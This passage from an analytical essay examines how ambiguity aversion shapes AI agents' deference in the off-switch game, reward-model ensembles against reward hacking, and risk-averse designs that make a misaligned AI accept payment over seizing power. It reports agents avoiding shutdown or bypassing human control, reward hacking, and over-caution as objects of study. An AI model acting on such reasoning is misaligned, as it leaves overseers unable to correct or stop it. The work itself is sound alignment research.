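- Tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which gives her U, or switches it off, which gives her 0.

A human who never makes mistakes lets the robot go ahead only if U is at least 0, so waiting gives her the larger of U and 0. In the running gamble, with the likelier value hypothesis first, the profiles are

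act (a, −a), stop (0, 0), wait (a, 0).

Waiting is at least as good as acting or stopping under both hypotheses, so every rule that satisfies monotonicity ranks it at least as high as either, whatever the agent's attitude to ambiguity. An expected utility agent who gives the bad hypothesis a baseline probability of 0.1 values waiting at 0.9a and acting at 0.8a. A maxmin agent who allows that probability to be as high as 0.4 values them at 0.6a and 0.2a.

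The plain variance penalty is an exception because it violates monotonicity. With λ = 0.1, waiting scores 0.9a − 0.009a², which is negative when a is above 100. The agent would then switch itself off rather than offer the human a choice that can't hurt her.

The argument assumes that the human makes the final decision. If she only gives advice, an ambiguity-averse agent might prefer not to hear it, just as the investor refused free information. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an agent might not defer if it doesn't value learning or isn't certain to learn what people prefer.

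### Wrong answers and the cost of asking

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, and each question costs 1 util. She then allows the task with probability 1 − e if it is good and with probability e if it is bad, so asking has the profile

((1 − e)a − 1, −ea − 1).

If b is the probability of the bad hypothesis, the expected utilities are

act: (1 − 2b)a
ask: (1 − e − b)a − 1
stop: 0.

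Asking is better than acting when

(b − e)a > 1.

For an expected utility agent, b is 0.1. If e is 0.05, the condition becomes 0.05a > 1, so the agent acts without asking when a is below 20 and asks when it is above. An agent can therefore ask more at high stakes without being ambiguity averse, because asking always loses 1 util, while the loss from a mistake grows with the size of the task.

If e is 0.15, the left side of the condition is −0.05a, so the expected utility agent never asks. The human is wrong more often than the agent would be if it always went ahead.

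The maxmin agent evaluates both acting and asking at b = 0.4. With e = 0.15, acting is worth 0.2a and asking is worth 0.45a − 1, so the agent asks when a is above 4.

For a multiplier agent with θ = 10, the values are

act: −10 ln[0.9 exp(−a/10) + 0.1 exp(a/10)]
ask: −10 ln[0.9 exp(−(0.85a − 1)/10) + 0.1 exp((0.15a + 1)/10)].

At a = 5, acting is worth 3.4 and asking 2.6. At a = 8 they are almost equal, at 4.67 and 4.64. At a = 10, acting is worth 5.1 and asking 5.9. The agent therefore starts to ask when a is about 8.

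The table also includes the confidence rule from the earlier numerical example, which sets the highest probability of the bad hypothesis at 0.35 plus 0.0025 for each util the option could lose.

| Rule | Asks if the human errs 5% of the time | Asks if the human errs 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | above 20 | never |
| Maxmin, probability up to 0.4 | above 2.9 | above 4 |
| Multiplier, θ = 10 | from 6 to 440 | from 8 to 147 |
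| Confidence rule | above 3.2 | above 4.6 |

Even the maxmin agent has a threshold for asking, although its choice between acting and stopping never depends on scale. We can remove the fixed penalty for asking to separate its effect from that of the decision rule. Without it, and with an error rate of 0.15, the expected utility agent still never asks and the maxmin agent asks at every scale. The multiplier agent acts without asking when a is below about 3 and asks above that, so only its threshold comes from caution that varies with the stakes.

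The multiplier agent also has an upper limit on asking. When a exceeds 147 utils, it stops without asking, because the human might wrongly approve the task. Asking loses 0.15a + 1 utils on average under the bad hypothesis. This agent refuses any option that loses more than 10 ln 10 (about 23) utils under a hypothesis with probability 0.1.

If an agent's caution depends on its principals' level, it asks less when it thinks they are doing well. If the smooth agent with φ(t) = −1/t and an error rate of 0.15 thinks their level is 100, it starts to ask when the stakes reach about 25 utils. If it thinks their level is 1,000, it starts at about 171. An agent that wrongly believes it has been helping its principals would therefore consult them less.

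### What extra questions cost

At a = 10 and e = 0.15, the maxmin agent asks, although acting has the higher mean utility under the baseline (8 compared with 6.5). It gives up 1.5 utils to protect against an error in the baseline. If the probability of the bad hypothesis were 0.4, asking would be better by 1.5 utils. The two options are equally good at a probability of 0.25, so the case for asking depends on whether the agent should take higher probabilities seriously.

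Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar problem when designers make a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. The extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait, but beyond a certain point it makes the robot less useful. In their simulations, this drop in usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

An agent can ask fewer questions by asking about a whole group of tasks at once. If the photo assistant considers a hundred deletions worth 1 util each, it wouldn't ask about any single deletion under any rule in the table. But the deletions all depend on whether the family treasures every picture, so together they are a task with a = 100. One question could settle them all, and with an error rate of 0.05 the assistant would ask it under every rule in the table.

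### When the agent distrusts the human

The human's error rate can be ambiguous too. Suppose a maxmin agent considers a range of probabilities for the bad hypothesis and a separate range for human error. It asks instead of acting only if the highest probability in the first range exceeds the highest in the second by more than 1/a. If both are 0.4, it never asks. The multiplier agent also becomes less willing to ask if it is as wary of the 0.15 error rate as of its probability for the bad hypothesis. It then asks only between about 10 and 38 utils.

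Ambiguity aversion can therefore be a reason to bypass human control as well as a reason to seek it. Sometimes an agent should ignore the human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent that is too pessimistic about its principals' judgement could treat competent adults the same way.

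Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer errors when more is at stake. In their model, the human allows an action worth U with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 10, she is wrong 27 percent of the time when 10 utils are at stake, but only 5 percent when 30 are. The expected utility agent then starts to ask at about 27 utils. The assumption is reasonable if people think harder about important choices, but a decision about a whole archive may also be harder to understand than one about a single picture. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

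The human may also know less than the agent about the situation. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) find in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* that the agent can then sometimes serve even a perfectly rational human best by avoiding shutdown. Such a human makes the best choice given what she knows, but she may not know why the agent's plan is good.

### Learning when to defer

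Benavoli and colleagues add a learning stage to the off-switch game. The human sends the robot a record of her choices between pairs of options, and the robot uses it to calculate a probability distribution over her utility function. The robot can then replace the status quo with a new option immediately, keep the status quo, or let her decide whether to replace it.

A fallible human in this model compares options with some random noise, so she makes more mistakes when two options are nearly equally good. If questions are free, the results are:

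| | Robot is certain what she values | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no errors | deferring is never worse | deferring is always optimal |
| She makes random errors | deferring is never optimal | it depends on the uncertainty and the errors |

A robot defers to a fallible human only if it is uncertain about her values, but uncertainty alone isn't enough. The condition (b − e)a > 1 gives the same result, since the agent never asks if b is 0. If asking has a downside, a robot that is certain of a human's values doesn't defer to her even if she makes no errors, because it doesn't expect to learn anything.

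Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. The robot never deferred when it used only its single best estimate of the human's utilities, but sometimes did when it tracked its uncertainty about them. Three ways of calculating that uncertainty led to similar decisions.

Deference can also fail because of how people have to report their preferences. When someone can't compare two options but has to choose one, her answers shift, and the robot mistakes this for error. If the robot is certain about her values, it then never defers to her, although she is fully rational. Benavoli and colleagues show that this problem goes away if she can report that two options are incomparable, and that deferring to a rational human is then never worse than the alternatives.

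The model assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It assumes that both players know the robot's initial beliefs and how noisy the human's choices are. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which first proved the main results, calls shared knowledge of the initial beliefs unlikely in practice and notes that real interactions may have more than one round.

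Some critics argue that the robot should use a set of probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a Bayesian can use precise probabilities to learn about imprecise preferences. This is a good answer when the human's preferences are incomplete, but it doesn't help when the preferences are clear and the robot's evidence doesn't support one probability for each possibility. Deferring to an error-free human is still safe then, because of monotonicity. If the human is fallible, the robot's decision also depends on its attitude to ambiguity.

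### Whose attitude should count?

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) asks whose attitudes to risk and ambiguity should guide a donor who wants to do good for others. The donor could use her own attitudes, those of the people she is trying to help, or objectively correct ones. Buchak leaves the question open, but expects many of the possible answers to favour caution because many people are averse to risk and ambiguity. The evidence on ambiguity aversion is mixed, since fewer than half of the subjects in the Rotterdam experiment were averse to ambiguity.

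*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares two models for AI agents. In the first, the agent is a proxy that represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. In the second, it is an off-the-shelf tool for achieving good outcomes, so its developers should set or tightly limit its attitude to risk. The report compares these arrangements to human professions. A personal assistant and a client can agree on how much freedom the assistant has, while lawyers must also follow their profession's rules.

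Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the proxy model with Nate and Kate, who both value a dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as one at a mediocre restaurant. Each has an even chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and is sure of one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate takes the chance and Kate doesn't, so an assistant booking for them needs to know their attitudes to risk as well as their tastes.

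The report concentrates on people who give extra weight to bad outcomes, and sets ambiguity aversion aside. The proxy model is harder to apply to ambiguity about values. Suppose Kate knows she would love the fashionable restaurant, but her assistant doesn't know this. The assistant can't learn from her caution about getting a table how to treat its own uncertainty about her taste, because she has no such uncertainty.

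Kate bears the consequences, though, so she has a strong claim to decide how much guesswork to allow. She could tell the assistant to ask before spending more than $100. Her limit would reflect how much she trusts the assistant, how much she dislikes interruptions and how she feels about mistakes, and the assistant wouldn't need to separate these. A spending limit would work less well for actions whose importance is in doubt, such as showing her letters to a neighbour, which costs nothing.

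For an assistant without such instructions, asking about attitudes first is worthwhile because one answer can guide many decisions. But the assistant still needs a starting attitude until it has the answer, and for a product with many users, the developer will usually have to choose it.

Buchak also asks whether donors should think individually or collectively. An individual donor treats everyone else's gifts as part of the status quo, while a group considers the combined effect of its gifts. Developers face a similar choice if thousands of copies of an assistant share a mistaken idea of what people value. Together the copies are taking a large gamble, even though each copy's part in it may look small. A developer that thinks collectively has more reason to be cautious, and can also spread the cost of a survey over all its users.

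### When doing nothing is the ambiguous option

Asking and waiting can be dangerous if the status quo is getting worse. Suppose the family's photo storage expires tonight, and the company will delete the archive unless someone pays. Paying lowers utility by 1 util whatever the family values. Losing the archive makes no difference under the tidy hypothesis, but lowers utility by 8 utils under the sentimental one, which again has a baseline probability of 0.1.

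| | Tidy | Sentimental | Baseline mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −8 | −0.8 |
| Pay | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An expected utility agent does nothing. An ambiguity-averse maxmin agent who puts the probability of the sentimental hypothesis between 0.05 and 0.4 values doing nothing at −3.2, so it intervenes.

The result reverses if the agent measures every option against doing nothing, as in the default method described earlier. Paying then has gains of (−1, 7). Its lowest expected gain is −0.6, at a probability of 0.05, so the maxmin agent does not pay to keep the archive. Setting the value of doing nothing to zero hides the ambiguity about the loss that doing nothing could cause.

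Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the utility of switching off to 0 and say that this loses no generality. That is true for expected utility, because subtracting the value of switching off under each hypothesis shifts every option's mean by the same amount. But the subtraction can change a maxmin agent's decision, as the archive case shows. If the human makes no errors and waiting loses nothing, deferring is still the best choice under every hypothesis, provided the human answers before the deadline.

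Suppose the assistant can send the family a message, which lowers utility by 0.1. The family makes no errors, and the chance of a reply before the deadline is r. If nobody replies, the archive is lost. The expected utility of asking is −0.1 under the tidy hypothesis and −8 + 7r − 0.1 under the sentimental one. The expected utility agent asks if r is above 0.14. The maxmin agent pays without asking unless r is above 0.82, because it gives more weight to the loss if nobody replies.

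The assistant could instead announce that it will pay unless the family objects. If nobody replies, the loss is now at most 1 util. The maxmin agent values asking at −1.1 + 0.6r, which is better than paying without asking when r is above 0.17. The agent's default action when nobody replies can therefore matter more than whether it asks.

Ambiguity aversion can favour a certain benefit over protection against disaster. In Buchak's example, a donor can choose between a programme that adds 1 util of expected good for certain and one that reduces the probability of losing 100 utils by about 0.01. If the reduction could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, the protection is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 utils, so a donor who judges it by its lowest expected utility prefers the certain programme. The ambiguity here is about how well the protection works, whereas in the archive example it is about how much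 harm doing nothing would cause, and paying removes that ambiguity. Buchak notes that ambiguity-averse donors can likewise have reason to support a programme that offsets ambiguity in the status quo.

Some theories of safe shutdown assume that stopping isn't harmful. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) discusses three conditions that Carey and Everitt proposed in 2023: the agent stops when told to, the human tells it to stop whenever stopping has the higher expected utility, and immediate shutdown has an expected utility of at least 0. The archive example violates the last condition if shutdown means nobody pays. The paper also proves that staying open to correction and being beneficial on balance are logically independent, so an agent could obey every command to stop and still do more harm than good.

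Benavoli and colleagues propose that a robot give a shutdown command priority over every task. They first consider a fixed bonus for obeying, but a robot with enough tasks could gain more by ignoring the command. They therefore use a lexicographic rule, which ranks options by obedience first and considers the tasks only to break ties, so the stakes of the tasks never affect whether the robot obeys.

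This is safe only if stopping is safe. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people can turn off an aircraft's autopilot because a qualified pilot is there to take over, and they recommend similar arrangements for other systems. The photo assistant could stop safely if the storage company kept unpaid archives for another month, because the family would then have time to answer.

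## Worst-case and dispersion penalties in trained AI systems

The photo assistant has a short list of value hypotheses, each with its own utility function, but developers of language models have no such list. In place of the principals' utility function, they usually use a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

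If r(y) is the score of response y, the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ is

1/(1 + exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂))).

Training adjusts a reward model's scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The scores still contain errors, and a language model that learns to maximise them will find responses that the reward model overrates. The scores then keep rising while the responses get worse by people's own standards, a problem researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

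### Disagreement in place of ambiguity

One defence is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Each model serves as a value hypothesis, and the models' scores for a response form that response's utility profile. Nobody knows how likely each model is to be right, so disagreement between them is a proxy for ambiguity.

The formula determines only the differences between scores, so adding 3 points to the score of every response to a question changes none of the predicted choices, just as adding 3 utils under the family hypothesis left the father's preferences unchanged. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the minimum and the median of several models' scores are meaningless if each model has its own arbitrary zero. They therefore add a training term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

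Under the formula, a gap of 1 point means that a person prefers the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 5 points means over 99 percent. But the gap measures how consistently people prefer a response, which can differ from how much they care. Nearly everyone may prefer a recipe without spelling mistakes, while people split evenly between safe and dangerous medical advice because few can tell them apart. A rule that becomes more cautious as score gaps widen would then be more cautious about the spelling than about the medical advice.

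*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) earlier applied similar caution to rewards that people write by hand. It treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants in the environments the designer had in mind. For example, a designer thinks only of grass and dirt paths, and the robot later meets lava. Many reward functions fit the designer's choice equally well but assign different rewards to lava. The planner samples some of them and picks the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest, so it avoids the lava. Like an agent that measures gains from a default action, the planner needs a common reference point for the sampled reward functions.

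### The minimum and the variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble, meaning a group of reward models:

- The mean is the average score.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score. It is a maxmin rule whose set contains every way of dividing probability among the models.
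- The uncertainty-weighted rule takes the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose five models give a response the scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, and all give a plainer response 0. The first response has a mean of 3, a minimum of −1 and a variance of 4. With λ = 0.5, its uncertainty-weighted score is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the uncertainty-weighted rule and the mean both select it, while the worst-case rule selects the plainer response. If every score doubles, the mean rises to 6 but the variance rises to 16, so the uncertainty-weighted score falls to −2 and that rule also selects the plainer response. As described earlier, a variance penalty can also rank a response below one that every model scores lower.

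Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. It chose between the two responses in each of many pairs written by a smaller language model, and in one version of the experiment they reversed a quarter of its choices to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same choices, with different random seeds, and used the five as an ensemble in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes up to 12,500 answers to a question and the ensemble picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to produce answers that the ensemble scores higher.

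With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved final answer quality by about 30 percent over single reward models, and by about 75 percent when a quarter of the choices were wrong. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the choices were noisy, because one model that badly overrates an answer can raise the average.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original language model. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which made the answers considerably worse. With noisy choices, the variance within the ensemble grew by about 2.5 times when the language model trained on the mean, but by only about 20 percent when it trained with the variance penalty. The variance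 penalty thus kept the language model close to answers on which the reward models agreed.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Agreement among reward models is reassuring only if the models make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues built each ensemble from copies of one pretrained network, which saves money but makes the copies similar. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much this matters by pretraining five networks at each of three sizes and turning each network into five reward models per task.

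All 25 models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time in two of the tasks. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same answers. Ensembles of models from different runs worked better than ensembles of models from the same run, and both worked better than single models.

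Eisenstein and colleagues found that some mistakes were common to every reward model. Training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, training for general quality made them too long, and chat assistants overused stock formats. The worst-case rule, which uses the minimum score, also did worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. It succeeded, however, in Coste and colleagues' experiment, where another reward model replaced human judgement.

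Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates long answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were 2 points better and the models scored them correctly. Only outside evidence of quality, such as an answer key, can distinguish the two cases.

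The penalties can't detect such an error either, because it shifts a response's whole profile by the same amount and the penalties don't depend on the profile's level. A premium that fell as the level rose would do worse, because it would make the agent less cautious about the overrated answer.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If J models have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

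σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.65 leaves 72 percent of a single model's error variance, and averaging a hundred still leaves 65 percent. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Searching through more candidate answers also makes the language model more likely to find one that all the scoring models overrate.

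Their direct comparison of the rules found little difference. The test used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The minimum and an uncertainty penalty each picked a correct answer 13 times, the mean 12 times and the best single model 9 times. The language model rarely solved these problems, so the test could not detect small differences between the rules. Ensembles also need more memory and computing power. To reduce these demands, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a measure of uncertainty that works with a single reward model.

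### Putting caution into the training

An ensemble adds caution to the scores, but training can also make the agent itself cautious. An agent with memory that trains on many related tasks normally learns to act like a Bayesian who maximises expected reward, and is therefore neutral towards ambiguity. In *Beyond Bayes-Optimality* (2022), Grau-Moya and colleagues produced agents that were sensitive to risk or ambiguity by changing how the tasks generate the agents' experience. They tested these agents on simple decision problems, which are very different from a modern assistant's tasks.

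Developers can also make the degree of caution adjustable. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a language model that takes a risk level α as an input. The training objective is the average reward over the worst fraction α of responses, so a smaller α favors more conservative answers. Sample responses became less conservative as α increased from 0.2 to 0.8.

If the bad state in the running gamble has a known probability of 0.1 and α = 0.4, the agent averages over the worst 40 percent of cases. The bad state makes up a quarter of these, so the gamble is worth 0.75a − 0.25a = 0.5a. The value is 0 when α is 0.2 and negative when α is smaller. For any fixed α, the sign of the value doesn't depend on a, so the agent accepts the gamble at every scale or at none. Someone could choose a lower α for more important decisions, much as Hill's cautiousness coefficient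 selects a larger set of probabilities, but they would first have to judge how important each decision is.

### Risk-averse AIs

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes that developers make AI systems cautious by training them to value each additional unit of money or computing power less than the last. If such a system turned out to have goals its developers didn't intend, it would prefer a modest but likely payment over a risky attempt to seize power, so people could pay it to cooperate.

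They recommend aiming for the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's own wealth, including the present value of its future income, and α sets its aversion to risk. (This α is unrelated to the risk level in the previous method.) Their main example uses α = 0.01 per dollar. This is the utility function of Bob, the earlier agent who disliked known risks as much as unknown ones, with $100 in place of $10. The AI would accept the running gamble in dollars up to about $220, however wealthy it was.

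Suppose this AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of giving it vast resources and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks that people would keep a promise of payment with a probability of 51 percent. Vast resources have a utility of almost 1, so rebelling is worth 0.5. A promise of x dollars is better if

0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires about $394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that is about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would demand more than half of all the resources it could seize, even if payment were certain.

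The aversion need not be this strong. With α = 0.000001, the AI is almost neutral towards gambles of about $1,000 but would still give up rebellion for about $3.94 million. Too much aversion could also lead the AI to prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a 51 percent chance of $394.

No payment will deter an AI that thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. A cautious AI could also wait until it was powerful enough to be nearly sure of success. Forethought accepts this limit and expects the benefits to come from deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their real goals or help with safety research.

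Unlike ambiguity aversion about values, this kind of caution protects the AI's own resources, and it applies even when all the probabilities are known. An assistant that avoids gambling with its own money may still delete a family's photographs without hesitation, since deleting them doesn't reduce its own resources.

Ambiguity aversion could interfere with the deal, because the outcome would depend on which option had the clearer odds. Suppose the AI is certain that rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, but thinks the probability of payment could be anything from 45 to 90 percent. A maxmin AI would then refuse every offer. If it thought rebellion's chance of success could be anything from 10 to 90 percent, it would accept an offer of just over $25.

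### From small prizes to enormous ones

Developers can train an AI on gambles for small sums, but it must also be cautious when it could gain an enormous amount. This is a demanding test with an exponential utility function, because the risk premium, the amount the AI would give up to avoid a known risk, changes greatly with the size of the gamble. The table shows how an AI with α = 0.01 values an even chance of winning a prize or nothing.

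| Prize | Average payoff | Value to the AI | Premium as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | $4.88 | 2.5% |
| $100 | $50 | $38 | 24% |
| $1,000 | $500 | $69 | 86% |
| $1 million | $500,000 | $69 | over 99.9% |

An AI that had learned only to value an even chance of winning a prize at 38 percent of that prize would behave correctly when the prize was $100, but would value the last gamble, for $1 million, at $380,000. To generalise correctly, it has to learn how the premium changes with the size of the prize.

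Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether this happens. They trained language models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered them hypothetical choices with astronomically larger prizes. An agent with α = 0.01 would choose the option called "Cooperate", but the riskier option had a higher average payoff.

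| Training of the model Qwen3-8B | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked risk-averse answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions in which options tie | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity directly | 39% |

The caution partly carried over across 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other models. But even the best versions failed to cooperate about 30 percent of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet a reliable safeguard.

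In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the desired character instead of showing the model correct choices. They wrote a "constitution" of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", together with the formula for the utility function. A copy of the model with the constitution in its instructions then served as the teacher for a copy without it. The training used open-ended situations and left out the numerical menus in the benchmark.

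On the benchmark's own format, character training was competitive with Zhang and colleagues' methods. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by asking the model to act through a software tool or to divide a budget freely, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for the earlier methods. For the two Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better.

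A model that always takes the safer option will usually be right on large gambles, so high scores on them can hide excessive caution. Dhoot and colleagues therefore included gambles where the target agent would be nearly indifferent. The larger Gemma model, which often answered without calculating, was too cautious on all of these. The training also unintentionally made all four models prefer immediate rewards more strongly.

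The caution transferred less strongly to choices about saving lives and about a user's money. For the user's money, this is partly intended, because under the constitution the model should follow the user's attitude to risk and apply its own only to its own resources. All these tests used imaginary payoffs, and a capable AI might choose differently with real resources at stake.

Some models become more cautious as the stakes rise without any such training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured risk premiums for six models at stakes of up to $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5 percent of a gamble's average payoff at the lowest stakes and roughly 15 percent at the highest, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 percent. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. The cause is unknown, but it might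 be human choices in the training data or later training in caution. A test with small sums would underestimate how cautious the larger models are when the sums are large.

### Caution by design and by accident

Only the exponential utility function is designed to make caution grow with scale. The variance penalty does so as a side effect, because squaring the differences makes it grow faster than the mean.

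| Method | What the agent is cautious about | Caution as scale rises | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble minimum | Disagreement between reward models | Stays in proportion | Form of the rule |
| Mean minus standard deviation | Disagreement between reward models | Stays in proportion | Form of the rule |
| Mean minus variance | Disagreement between reward models | Grows faster than the scores | Accident of squaring |
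| Average over the worst share α | Low-scoring responses | Stays in proportion unless someone changes α | User's setting |
| Exponential utility | Risk to the AI's own resources | Grows faster than the payoffs | Design |
| Larger models without special training | Risk to money | Grows faster than the payoffs | Unknown |

None of the first five rules makes caution depend on the level, which is measured in reward points for the first four rules and in dollars for the fifth, the exponential utility function.

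The experiments don't connect the two kinds of caution. The ensemble studies deal with uncertainty about values, but they use summaries, chat answers and mathematics problems, in which the language model can't decline a task or ask a question. Coste and colleagues varied the size of the reward models, the amount of training data and the noise, but not how much a response mattered. The studies of risk aversion vary the stakes over a very wide range, but they give the model the probabilities. Dhoot and colleagues came closest to testing ambiguity when they replaced the numbers with words such as "likely", but their constitution tells the model to convert such words into a single probability before calculating.

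None of these studies tests whether an assistant that is unsure what people value would delete a few of a family's photographs without asking, but ask before deleting the whole archive. Such a test would need tasks that differ in importance while the evidence about the family's wishes stays the same. Otherwise the assistant might ask about the archive only because the task was unfamiliar. The test would also have to request the deletion of the archive in small batches, to see whether the assistant kept track of how much it had already deleted.
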